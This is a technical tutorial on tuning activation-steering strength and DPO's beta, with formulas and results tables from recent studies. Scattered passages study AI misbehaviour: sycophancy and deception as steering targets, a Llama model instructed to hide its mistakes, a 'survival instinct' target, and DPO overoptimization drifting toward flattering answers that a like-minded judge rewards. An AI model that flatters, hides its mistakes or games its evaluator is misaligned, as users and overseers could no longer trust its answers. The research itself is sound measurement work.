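Peaks are often flat and hard to locate, so it is better to compare how each measure changes between the two strengths. When the strength increases from 5 to 7, the judge's score rises by 4 and the human ratings fall by 4. If each change has a standard error of 1, sampling error is very unlikely to explain why they move in opposite directions.

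A disagreement between two measures is evidence that one of them is wrong only if both measure the same goal. If coherence falls while the wanted trait is still increasing, as in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, both measures may be right. People want both coherence and the trait, so the selection rule has to balance them.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering on multiple-choice questions with steering in free text. In free text, the sycophancy score changed as expected, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steering away from sycophancy and 2.77 when steering toward it. But steering toward refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the model was steered toward it or away from it. In 12 of 288 matched sets of free-text answers, at least one answer never ended, a fault that multiple-choice questions could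 not reveal.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may share a flaw. Two language-model judges that both give long answers higher scores could both peak at a strength of 7. A second measure is more useful if it is likely to fail in a different way, as human ratings or a count of factual errors might. If it disagrees with the score, the engineer still has to read answers at the strength each measure rates highest to find out which measure is wrong.

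## Choosing and checking the strength of activation steering

Activation steering is convenient to tune because an engineer can build the vector once and then test any strength by changing one number, without retraining. The harder steps are putting the strength on a meaningful scale and choosing a layer before the sweep, and checking afterward whether the best-scoring strength still works on new questions, in free text and in long conversations.

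### Building and scaling the vector

Engineers usually build a steering vector by running the model on examples with and without the wanted behaviour and taking the difference between the two sets' average activations. Which activations they use strongly affects how well the vector can work at any strength. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared several choices on three models and 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding happy or refusing to answer. They counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and stayed readable. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour, just before the model starts to answer, succeeded 48% of the time at their best settings. Vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour succeeded 20% of the time. If no strength in a sweep has much effect, rebuilding the vector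 may therefore help more than trying a wider range of strengths.

The coefficient α means little without the lengths of the vector and of the activations it changes. A more useful number is the size of the push relative to a typical activation at that layer:

r = α‖v‖/‖h‖

With a vector of length 10, activations of length 50 and α = 2, r is 0.4. Most language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, so an activation's direction matters more than its length. If the vector is at right angles to the original activation, the cosine between the steered activation and the vector is r/√(1 + r²). This is 0.10 at r = 0.1, 0.37 at 0.4, 0.71 at 1 and 0.98 at 5. Raising r from 5 to 10 changes almost nothing, because the steered activation already points almost entirely along the vector. It makes sense, then, to start with values of r that double each time, such as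 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, instead of equally spaced ones.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) scales the vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average distance between the two sets of examples. The difference between the two sets' averages already has this length without scaling, which may be why α = 1 worked best for such vectors on all four models in the main comparison of *FaithSteer-BENCH*. Three other kinds of vector do not have this length, and their best α was 20 on three of the models and 2 on the fourth.

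### Why most words become likelier and then less likely

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the shape of steering curves with a very simple language model. They divide its vocabulary into separate concepts. For example, lowercase letters could be one concept and capitals another. Every context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept. The model learns one activation for each context and converts it into next-token scores with a single matrix. The researchers assume the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

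Let M(z) be the average log probability of token z after contexts with the target concept, minus its average log probability after contexts without it. Because one matrix converts activations into log probabilities, up to a constant shared by all tokens, adding αv raises the score of z by αM(z). The steered probability is therefore

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(y)e^(αM(y))

where p(z) is the unsteered probability and the sum covers every token y.

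Increasing α makes a token more likely only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering favours tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Once the average exceeds a token's M, increasing α further makes that token less likely. Tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability at a lower α than those inside it, so moderate steering favours the concept without immediately reducing the output to one or two words.

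The peak depends on the prompt because the average depends on the starting probabilities, which differ between prompts. Suppose the only possible next words are "table", "pleasant" and "joyful", with M values of 0, 1 and 2. One prompt starts with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a more cheerful prompt starts with 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Prompt and word | α = 0 | α = 0.9 | α = 2.25 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
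| Neutral prompt, "pleasant" | 9% | 19% | 32% | 6% |
| Neutral prompt, "joyful" | 1% | 5% | 34% | 94% |
| Cheerful prompt, "pleasant" | 30% | 38% | 23% | 2% |
| Cheerful prompt, "joyful" | 10% | 31% | 72% | 98% |

The model is most likely to produce "pleasant" near α = 2.25 on the neutral prompt and near 0.9 on the cheerful one. At 2.25, its output still varies somewhat on the neutral prompt, but on the cheerful prompt it produces "joyful" almost three times in four. A single strength for all prompts is therefore a compromise, even with error-free measurements.

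According to the theory, when α is near zero, cross-entropy rises by about ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. The target concept's probability changes roughly in proportion to α, so halving a small strength roughly halves the effect but cuts the rise in cross-entropy to about a quarter. This is a good reason to include some small strengths in the grid.

At very large α, the steering vector overwhelms the prompt in real models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the next-token scores then approach a fixed set that depends only on the vector, so cross-entropy stops rising. An engineer who tested only large strengths could mistake this plateau for stability, even though the prompt has almost no effect on the output.

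These results explain why their selection rule first finds the breaking point and then searches below it within a limit on cross-entropy. The first step can take little compute, because comparing next-token probabilities across a few different prompts doesn't require generating or grading full answers. The second step still requires a sweep, and somebody has to choose the limit.

The theory treats a concept as a set of words, which suits joy better than sycophancy, because a model can flatter someone without using any particular word. Real prompts also mix many concepts. Still, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted rise and fall for most of the tokens they tracked in real models, so the basic mechanism seems to hold outside the simple model.

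### What measured curves look like

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, deception, stock characters such as pirates, and famous people. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As steering strength increased, the trait score peaked and then fell, as described above, while coherence and relevance declined throughout and approached zero at the largest strengths.

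In the simple model, by contrast, the total probability of the target concept keeps rising. The two results are compatible because a judge grades whole answers, and a page of repeated pirate words contains plenty of the concept but imitates a pirate poorly. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' own tests, the share of answers showing a concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but for some layers and concepts a dash or full stop became the most likely next token and the text degenerated in a similar way.

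The best strength also depended on the behaviour. A minority of traits, mostly formatting ones, improved with stronger steering, while imitations of famous people broke down at lower strengths. The ranking of the other categories is less certain. Stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits in the sweep, but in Bas and Novak's comparison of steering with prompting they averaged 67.1 and personality traits averaged 90.8.

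Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much steering degraded models' output when a tool chose the strength. The tool, Goodfire's Auto Steer, takes a written request such as "be funny", finds relevant sparse autoencoder features and sets their values. Sprejer and colleagues tried 14 requests on 171 MMLU questions and asked the models to explain their reasoning. A language-model judge graded behaviour and coherence on scales up to 5.

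| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, request in prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, request in prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

On the smaller model, Auto Steer scored 0.36 points higher on behaviour than prompting but lost 20 points of accuracy. Few people would accept that trade, but this result is for only one steering strength, and a weaker setting might have kept much of the gain while losing less accuracy. The researchers also counted missing answers as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy came from garbled or unfinished responses.

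The averages don't describe a typical answer, because behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5. Steering tended to work fully or hardly at all. Differences between prompts, like those in the three-word example, could cause this. An engineer who sees an average of 3.3 should look at the spread of scores before raising the strength, because an increase meant to help the weak answers may ruin the ones that already work.

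Requiring a minimum coherence score would have caught only some of the damage to accuracy. Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was about 0.3, and 10% to 30% of answers with nearly perfect coherence were wrong. An engineer who cares about factual answers therefore needs to measure accuracy as well.

### Choosing the layer, then the strength

The same push can have a large effect at one layer and almost none at another. The shortcut that Hundia and colleagues use to avoid sweeping every layer ranks layers by how well the steering vector separates the training examples. They calculate the separation from each example's position along the vector:

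d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

where the plus and minus signs mark examples with and without the behaviour. If the two averages are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4.

Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took five runs instead of 110 and achieved a median of 83% of the full search's improvement on multiple-choice questions. In free text, it achieved 89% with vectors averaged over whole responses, but only 33% with vectors from the last response token. Trying the top three layers is safer but can still fall well short of the full search. With whole-response vectors for survival instinct on Llama, the best of those three layers scored 0.50, compared with 0.76 for the full search.

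Bas and Novak found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict which behaviours they could steer well (correlation −0.045). This result is compatible with the shortcut because they compared different behaviours at one layer using the raw difference, whereas Hundia and colleagues compared layers for a single behaviour and divided the difference by the spread. A large d′ is a reason to try a layer first, but it doesn't guarantee steering will work there.

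The shortcut also uses the validation score to choose the strength. At each layer, Hundia and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 and kept the one with the highest score. For free text, they first excluded any strength at which four or more of the 32 answers got a fluency score below 1 out of 2. Without this filter, a judge could score nonsense as a successful hallucination, which would favor the strength that produced it.

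A grid of steering strengths should include negative values, even when the direction seems obvious. Kelkar and colleagues took vectors for roles such as scientist and contrarian from an existing library. Steering toward either of these two roles reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen they had to steer away from the role to reduce it.

Herbster and colleagues discarded any remaining setting with less than 90% of the coherence of the model's normal, well-behaved answers, then chose the one with the highest trait score. They were trying to restore honesty in a Llama model instructed to hide its mistakes. Their three steering methods reached honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence of 87 to 89.

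### Warning signs in a sweep

**The best score is at the edge of the grid.** This usually means the grid was too short, but the engineer should read the answers at the edge before trying larger values. Kelkar and colleagues' pacifist vector made Qwen repeat itself at +500, the largest value on their list, and extending the grid would only have produced more broken text. If the answers at the edge are readable and the score is still rising, it makes sense to continue. If they are broken, the scoring method gives high marks to broken text and needs fixing.

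**One strength scores far above its neighbours.** With a dozen strengths, chance alone puts at least one of them two standard errors above its true score about a quarter of the time. The engineer can score that strength and its neighbours again on new prompts. If the spike disappears, it was probably luck. If it remains, the effect is real but may be a quirk, such as a sudden preference for one answer letter.

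**A random vector can work almost as well as a chosen one.** Kelkar and colleagues measured sycophancy as the log probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer. On Qwen, ten random vectors at strength +200 lowered this difference by 0.76 on average, which roughly halves the odds of agreeing, with a standard deviation of 0.91 across vectors. The three role vectors the researchers focused on (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than the random average. If random effects follow a normal distribution, between 4% and 16% of random vectors would do at least as well as a given role vector, depending on the role.

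On Gemma, random vectors changed the measure by only −0.15, and the same three roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that, so the evidence that the direction matters is much stronger for Gemma. All three roles also passed a significance test on both models, but that test compared them with no steering, so it can't show whether steering equally strongly in another direction would have had the same effect.

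Ten random vectors are enough to reveal a problem like the one on Qwen but not to rule one out, because a vector no better than random would still beat all ten about one time in 11. With 19 random vectors, it would do so one time in 20. The engineer should run the random vectors at the chosen strength and scale them to the same length as the real vector, because a shorter random vector would make the real one look better than it is.

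**A gain on multiple-choice questions disappears in free text.** *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested MERA, which adjusts the steering strength for each input. On single-token refusal questions with Gemma 2 2B, MERA corrected every answer that had lacked the wanted behaviour. On a free-text refusal task, it corrected 1% of such answers, and perplexity was 18.1, compared with 6.9 for an ordinary vector at a fixed strength. One answer consisted largely of the word "here". MERA steers only once when the answer is a single letter, but in free text it steers at every token, and each damaged word becomes part of the context for the next.

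Steering can also change a model's free text without changing its multiple-choice answers. In one example from Kelkar and colleagues, steering toward the skeptic made Gemma openly disagree with a user's philosophy in free text, but its multiple-choice answer to the same prompt stayed the same. If people will read the model's answers, the engineer should choose the strength on free text. A multiple-choice test can still help to narrow the range of strengths quickly.

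### Whether chosen strengths hold up

*FaithSteer-BENCH* tests this by keeping one fixed strength for each method and model. Its developers steered toward eight behaviours with four methods, using multiple-choice questions. The score is the average probability the model gives to the target answer. For each strength, they took a fixed quantile of the scores across the calibration datasets, then selected the strength with the highest result. An appendix describes the search as balancing strength with coherence, but the formal rule has no term for coherence or general ability, and the benchmark measures usefulness only after the strength is chosen.

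The table gives some results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. CAA uses a difference of averages, PCA and TopPC use principal components, and ITI uses a classifier's direction. RACE is a reading comprehension exam, and the last two columns give changes in accuracy averaged over all eight behaviours.

| Method | Strength | Hallucination score | Refusal score | RACE (points) | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
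| No steering | 0 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| CAA | 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| PCA | 20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −20.4 | −14.4 |
| TopPC | 20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | −19.9 | −14.0 |
| ITI | 20 | 0.83 | 0.77 | −9.6 | −5.3 |

PCA and TopPC made both behaviours worse than no steering, even though the strengths tried included zero. A strength chosen for eight behaviours together can harm some of them. ITI gave slightly better control than CAA but reduced general ability far more. The selection rule ignored that loss, so a weaker ITI setting might have kept most of the control and done less damage.

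The benchmark then applies three pass-or-fail tests, which it calls gates:

- **Control:** the score is at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's, accuracy on the behaviour rises by at least 5 points, and results don't vary too much between questions.
- **Usefulness:** general ability falls by no more than 2 points.
- **Robustness:** under the worst kind of altered prompt, the score stays at 80% or more of its normal value.

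For refusal, the developers report results on all three gates for CAA and ITI on four models. All eight combinations failed the control gate, which requires an improvement of 0.15, although CAA's improvement from 0.65 to 0.77 on Llama-2-7B-Chat is still worth having. CAA passed the usefulness gate and ITI failed it on every model. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

That single pass is misleading. The hardest altered prompts presented the question in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. CAA's score on Gemma-7B fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of its normal value and counts as a pass. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, which is only 66% and counts as a fail, even though 0.51 is the higher score. Both scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options. The models may have been unable to read the question, in which case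 these results are weak evidence about steering.

The milder changes are more informative. On the hallucination questions, giving Llama-2-7B-Chat a role to play lowered CAA's score from 0.78 to 0.67 and ITI's from 0.83 to 0.68. Relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2 instead lowered CAA's score to 0.72 and ITI's to 0.68. ITI therefore scored only 0.01 higher than CAA with the role prompt and 0.04 lower with the relabelled options. However, giving Llama-2-13B-Chat a role raised CAA's refusal score from 0.75 to 0.86. To tell how much of a change comes from steering, an engineer should also run the unsteered model on the altered prompts.

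Ye and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence. For their main results, they chose the best layers and strength using the same questions on which they reported success, so they repeated the central comparison on five random splits of the questions. In each split, they chose the layers and strength on validation questions and measured success on the rest. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was with vectors from the end of the prompt than with vectors from finished answers.

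| Model | Same questions | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma | 30.5 | 28.1 |

The advantage shrank by only 8% to 9%. Both kinds of vector had the same chance to benefit from lucky settings, so much of the inflation would have cancelled out in the comparison. The check therefore supports the ranking of the vectors more than it supports their success rates. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that those rates may be higher than a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

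With repeated splits, tuning and test questions can overlap. Kelkar and colleagues disclosed such an overlap, but it probably had little effect, because the reused questions could influence only a choice among eight nonzero strengths. An engineer can avoid the overlap by setting the test questions aside once and splitting only the rest.

Longer conversations can expose faults that don't show up in single answers. Herbster and colleagues chose their settings using single answers, then ran five-turn conversations about honesty and ten-turn conversations about compassion. Steering every token by the same amount caused a lot of repetition, both within answers and between turns. Two methods that changed only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary kept the trait with much less repetition. For a chatbot, the engineer should therefore include a few full conversations when checking the chosen strength.

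### Letting the strength vary with the input

Since the best strength differs between prompts, some methods calculate it for each input or even each token, but they still have settings that somebody has to choose.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to recognise unwanted content such as toxicity. Their method, DSAS, uses the classifier's output g, between 0 and 1, to mix the original activation t with the steered one:

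t′ = (1 − g)t + gT(t; λ)

T is any steering method and λ is its overall strength. Harmless tokens get a g near 0 and hardly change, so the engineer can use a larger λ with less damage to ordinary text.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues swept λ from 0 to 10. For their results table, they chose the value with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity by no more than 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, toxicity was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with CAA and 9.8% with CAA and DSAS. On Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 18.5%, 4.5% and 3.5%. The researchers chose λ using the same toxicity scores they report, so the steered figures are probably a little optimistic. But DSAS also had the better trade-off across the full range of strengths, so the case for it doesn't depend on the selected values.

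In-Distribution Steering (IDS) replaces the sweep with a formula. Vogels and colleagues collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behaviour, reduce them to a few dimensions, and measure how far a new activation lies from their centre, allowing for the natural spread in each direction. They then choose

α = the largest value for which distance(h + αv) ≤ ε

where ε is a limit that 95% of the example activations satisfy. If no strength brings the activation inside the limit, IDS uses the one that brings it closest. The constraint reduces to a quadratic equation, so the model can solve for α at every token.

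With this formula, choosing the strength means choosing ε. Vogels and colleagues also set how much of the variation to keep when reducing the dimensions (40%) and how well the vector must classify examples before they steer at a layer. When they varied these settings on Gemma 2 2B, steering scores were best when they kept 30% to 42% of the variation, and slightly better with a looser distance limit. Those scores measured changes in behaviour but not the quality of free text. Tuning ε on them would therefore favour stronger steering, just as tuning α on a trait score does.

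IDS used the same settings in every experiment. In free text, it corrected an average of 86% of the answers that lacked the wanted behaviour on the refusal task, 52% on a task about preferring immediate rewards and 25% on hallucination. An ordinary steering vector at a fixed strength of 1 corrected 84%, 5% and 6%. That strength was about right for refusal and apparently too weak for the other two, so choosing a strength for each behaviour might have closed part of the gap. A fair comparison would need a full sweep of fixed strengths. Vogels and colleagues tried only 1 and 1.5, which leaves open how much of IDS's advantage comes from adjusting to each token.

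MERA can fail when one of these hidden settings, its threshold, doesn't suit the task. Vogels and colleagues calibrated the threshold on a dataset for detecting spam text messages and used the same value for every task. MERA worked well on many single-token tasks but produced broken text on the free-text refusal task, where it steered more than twice as strongly as IDS on average.

| Method | What it sets automatically | What people still choose |
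|---|---|---|
| Layer choice by d′ | The layers to try | Strength, fluency filter, number of layers |
| DSAS | How much each token changes | Overall strength, dimensions kept, minimum classifier accuracy |
| IDS | Strength at each token | Distance limit, variation kept, minimum classification score |
| Herbster and colleagues' boundary methods | Which tokens change and by how much | Layer, coefficient, whether to steer the prompt |

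An engineer who uses one of these methods should sweep the settings in the last column that most affect the output, just as with α. These are mainly λ for DSAS and probably ε for IDS. The default values are a reasonable place to start, but they come from particular models and tasks. The engineer should also record the strengths the method actually applies, because a few extreme ones can ruin an answer even when the average is moderate.

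## Choosing beta in direct preference optimization

In three DPO sweeps from 2026, the best values of beta were 5, about 0.02 and 0.002, even though all three used beta in the same way in the same loss. Copying a value from a published study avoids a separate training run for each candidate, but the copied value may be far from the best one for a new setup.

### What beta means in theory

DPO comes from an objective with two parts: the average reward of the model's answers, minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before preference training. The model that maximizes this objective, called the ideal policy, gives answer y to prompt x with probability

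π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the better one's reward is higher by 1. The ideal policy then favours the better answer by odds of exp(1/β) to 1. It gives that answer 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and over 99.99% at β = 0.1, so lowering β further changes almost nothing in this example.

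The starting probabilities also matter. If the reference model gives the better answer only 1% of the time, that answer's ideal share is 2.7% at β = 1, 6.9% at β = 0.5 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

Beta has meaning only relative to the size of the reward gaps, since doubling both the rewards and beta leaves the ideal policy unchanged. DPO infers the scale of the rewards from how often people prefer one answer to another. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer the first of two answers is σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a gap of 1, people choose the better answer 73% of the time. In the example, the ideal policy at β = 1 also chooses the better answer 73% of the time, while at β = 0.1 it almost always does.

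To get a loss, DPO solves the formula for the ideal policy for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(βΔ)

where

Δ = log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

and π_θ is the model in training. The margin Δ is zero at the start. It grows as the model makes the preferred answer likelier relative to the rejected one.

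### Why beta does not fix how far the model moves

If the training data records many people's votes on the same pair and 73% favour one answer, the average loss on that pair is lowest at Δ = 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 0.2 at β = 5. But most datasets have one label per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as Δ grows, whatever β is. In practice, the model stops changing because the learning rate is small, the data runs out, or changes that help one pair hurt another.

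Beta also affects the speed of training. The gradient of the loss is proportional to βσ(−βΔ), so with a small beta it starts small and shrinks slowly as Δ grows. It falls to half its starting size when Δ reaches 11 at β = 0.1, but already at 0.22 when β = 5. A short run with a small beta may end before the model has changed much, which could explain why Kruzhilov's models hardly moved at very small beta. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradients and remove much of the difference in starting size, so other runs may not show the same pattern.

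Answer length also matters, because Δ sums the changes over all the tokens in an answer. A total change of 10 is 0.1 per token in a 100-token answer and 0.01 per token in a 1,000-token answer. A beta that works for short answers may therefore be too large for long ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that the effect of beta depends on the model and the loss. It tested the same seven betas on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the smallest model moved much further from its reference than the others. IPO, a variant of DPO, replaces the logarithm in the loss with a squared error that is lowest at one particular margin. At the same beta, IPO generally produced a smaller KL divergence than DPO.

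A sweep over beta should record each trained model's measured KL divergence from the reference model. To measure it, the engineer samples answers to the validation prompts from the trained model, subtracts the reference model's log probability of each answer from the trained model's, and averages the differences. The record should state whether this is a total per answer or an average per token. Two runs with different betas but similar divergence and similar scores may have produced nearly the same model. If the divergence barely changes across the sweep, the learning rate or the number of steps is probably limiting how far the models move from the reference, and the sweep is a poor test of beta.

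The validation loss can't replace a score for choosing beta, because beta is part of the loss. The same model, with a margin of 5 on a pair, has a loss on that pair of 0.47 at β = 0.1 and 0.08 at β = 0.5. Even at a fixed beta, the loss is a poor guide. In the Pythia experiments, the quality of a model's summaries had little relation to its loss or to how often it ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one.

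### Overoptimization without a reward model

The Pythia models were trained to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged how often their summaries beat the ones in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much like the gold score in Gao and colleagues' curves. This happened with DPO, IPO and SLiC, though the largest model's win rate fell little or not at all with IPO.

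DPO trains no separate reward model, so the paper attributes the decline to the loss, which compares answers in the dataset and doesn't directly limit the probability of any others. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer 45% of the time, the rejected answer 45%, and a third, unrated answer 10%. Training could move these shares to 90%, 9% and 1%, or to 10%, 1% and 89%. The loss is the same in both cases because the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely as the rejected one, but in the second case the model mostly gives the unrated answer.

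In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to unrated answers. The preferred answers also became less likely during training. That alone is not a sign of failure, since the summaries improved at first during the same kind of drop.

Training time changes which beta looks best. With the smallest values of beta, most of the largest models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. An engineer who scores only the final models will therefore tend to choose a larger beta than one who also scores intermediate checkpoints. Saving those checkpoints requires no extra training, but each one is another candidate that could score best by luck.

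A large beta doesn't protect against every shortcut. Preference datasets often favour longer answers, and models trained with DPO learn to write them. At all three model sizes, length explained more of what the model had learned when the KL budget was small. The paper suggests that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest pattern in the data. Correcting for length improved the trade-off at some KL distances but did not stop the later decline.

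### One sweep, several winners

The choice of score can decide the choice of beta, even when all the scores come from the same models. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, used DPO to make small models summarize news articles without inventing facts. They built the rejected answers by inserting errors into good summaries. To choose beta, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on part of the data at seven values:

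| Beta | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2604 | 0.2579 | 0.6461 | 0.6361 |
| 0.3 | 0.2622 | 0.2618 | 0.6489 | 0.6343 |
| 0.4 | 0.2632 | 0.2624 | 0.6500 | 0.6471 |
| 0.5 | 0.2615 | 0.2592 | 0.6482 | 0.6511 |
| 0.6 | 0.2626 | 0.2601 | 0.6475 | 0.6475 |
| 0.7 | 0.2639 | 0.2660 | 0.6494 | 0.6362 |
| 0.8 | 0.2624 | 0.2608 | 0.6482 | 0.6511 |

ROUGE-L and METEOR compare the words of a summary with those of one written by a person, and BERTScore compares their meanings. Faithfulness is the share of statements in the summary that the article supports, according to GPT-4o. ROUGE-L and METEOR are highest at a beta of 0.7 and BERTScore at 0.4. Faithfulness is equally high at 0.5 and 0.8, and Lakara and colleagues chose 0.5 for all their experiments.

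These differences are too small to support any of the choices. Faithfulness varies by 0.017 over the sweep, while the DPO model of the same size has a standard deviation of 0.02 in the main results. Faithfulness also drops at 0.7 and returns to its maximum at 0.8, which looks like noise rather than a trend. The engineer would have chosen 0.8 under a rule that prefers the weaker intervention in a tie.

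Faithfulness alone was also an odd score for choosing beta, because a very short summary can be perfectly faithful and still leave out most of the story. Lakara and colleagues point this out, and they compare their finished models on an average of faithfulness and completeness. Using that average in the beta sweep too would have matched the goal more closely.

### When the judge shares the labels' taste

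Language models now label much preference data and also judge the results. If the labels and the judgements favour the same kinds of answers, a small beta will tend to score higher whether or not its answers are better.

Under the formula for the ideal policy, the average reward expressed by the labels rises as 1/β increases, at a rate equal to the variance of that reward among the policy's current answers. A variance is never negative, so the average reward never falls as beta gets smaller. A judge who scored answers by exactly that reward would therefore always give the highest score to the smallest beta on the list. The average true value of the answers changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and reward. It rises while answers with higher rewards are better on the whole, and falls once they are worse.

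Suppose the reference model gives three answers equally often. A curt answer has a reward of 0 and a true value of 0, a helpful one has a reward of 1 and a true value of 1, and a flattering one has a reward of 1.5 but a true value of 0.4.

| Beta | Share of flattering answers | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 44% | 1.01 | 0.52 |
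| 1 | 55% | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.32 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 1.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.50 | 0.40 |

At first, training mainly removes curt answers, which helps. Later it mainly replaces helpful answers with flattering ones. Of the betas in the table, 1 gives the best answers, and at 0.2 the model's answers are already worse than before training. A judge whose preferences match the labels would choose 0.1.

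*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports an experiment close to this arrangement. They trained a large judge, called Gold, on Reddit votes about short stories, then used Gold's labels on pairs of stories to train smaller judges. A smaller judge supplied the preferences for online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choice between them. Finally, Gold rated the trained models. All the judges and models are from the Qwen3 family.

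The smallest of five betas, 0.002, gave the highest rating. Its best checkpoint reached 1122 Elo, a rating computed from pairwise comparisons, compared with 357 at β = 0.1. Ratings mostly fell as beta rose, though 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Raychev and colleagues make clear that these ratings measure quality as judged by Gold. Gold's choices matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and nobody has checked Gold's judgments on stories from the trained models.

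A small check with another judge gives some reason for caution about Gold's ratings. In two settings, Gold rated models trained by judges that answer directly 135 and 269 points above models trained by judges that reason first. On the usual Elo scale, those leads mean winning about 68% and 82% of comparisons. A much larger Qwen3 model preferred stories from the models trained by direct-answer judges in 17 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. Raychev and colleagues did not repeat this check for beta. They also found that the top-rated checkpoint in the first setting was repetitive, with 94% of its stories beginning with the same line.

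An older case comes from reinforcement learning. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared DPO with PPO, which first trains a reward model on the preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. Beta is the coefficient of the KL penalty in PPO, and they report that tuning it matters for performance. Their comparison of reward models shows how far a judged benchmark can depart from other measures:

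| Training data of the 70-billion-parameter reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | School mathematics | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, UltraFeedback | 26.7% | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| Mixture of datasets | 31.6% | 51.5% | 61.8 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests. An engineer using only that benchmark would have chosen the mixture and lost 6.5 points in mathematics. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and is also AlpacaEval's usual judge, but this overlap doesn't obviously explain the result, because the reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone had the lower win rate. Judged benchmarks can therefore diverge from other measures for other reasons, such as the judge giving higher scores to a certain style.

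The simplest protection is to use a judge and a data-labelling model from different developers, and to include at least one score that needs no judge, such as the share of correct answers.

### Why the best values differ so much

The highest of the three values, 5, comes from Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev's *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on sums it already solved in all eight attempts, to see whether this would help it with longer sums. Since every answer in the training data was correct, the model itself judged which of two solutions was better written. The score, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that give the right answer.

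| Model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10.63% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions | 14.62% |

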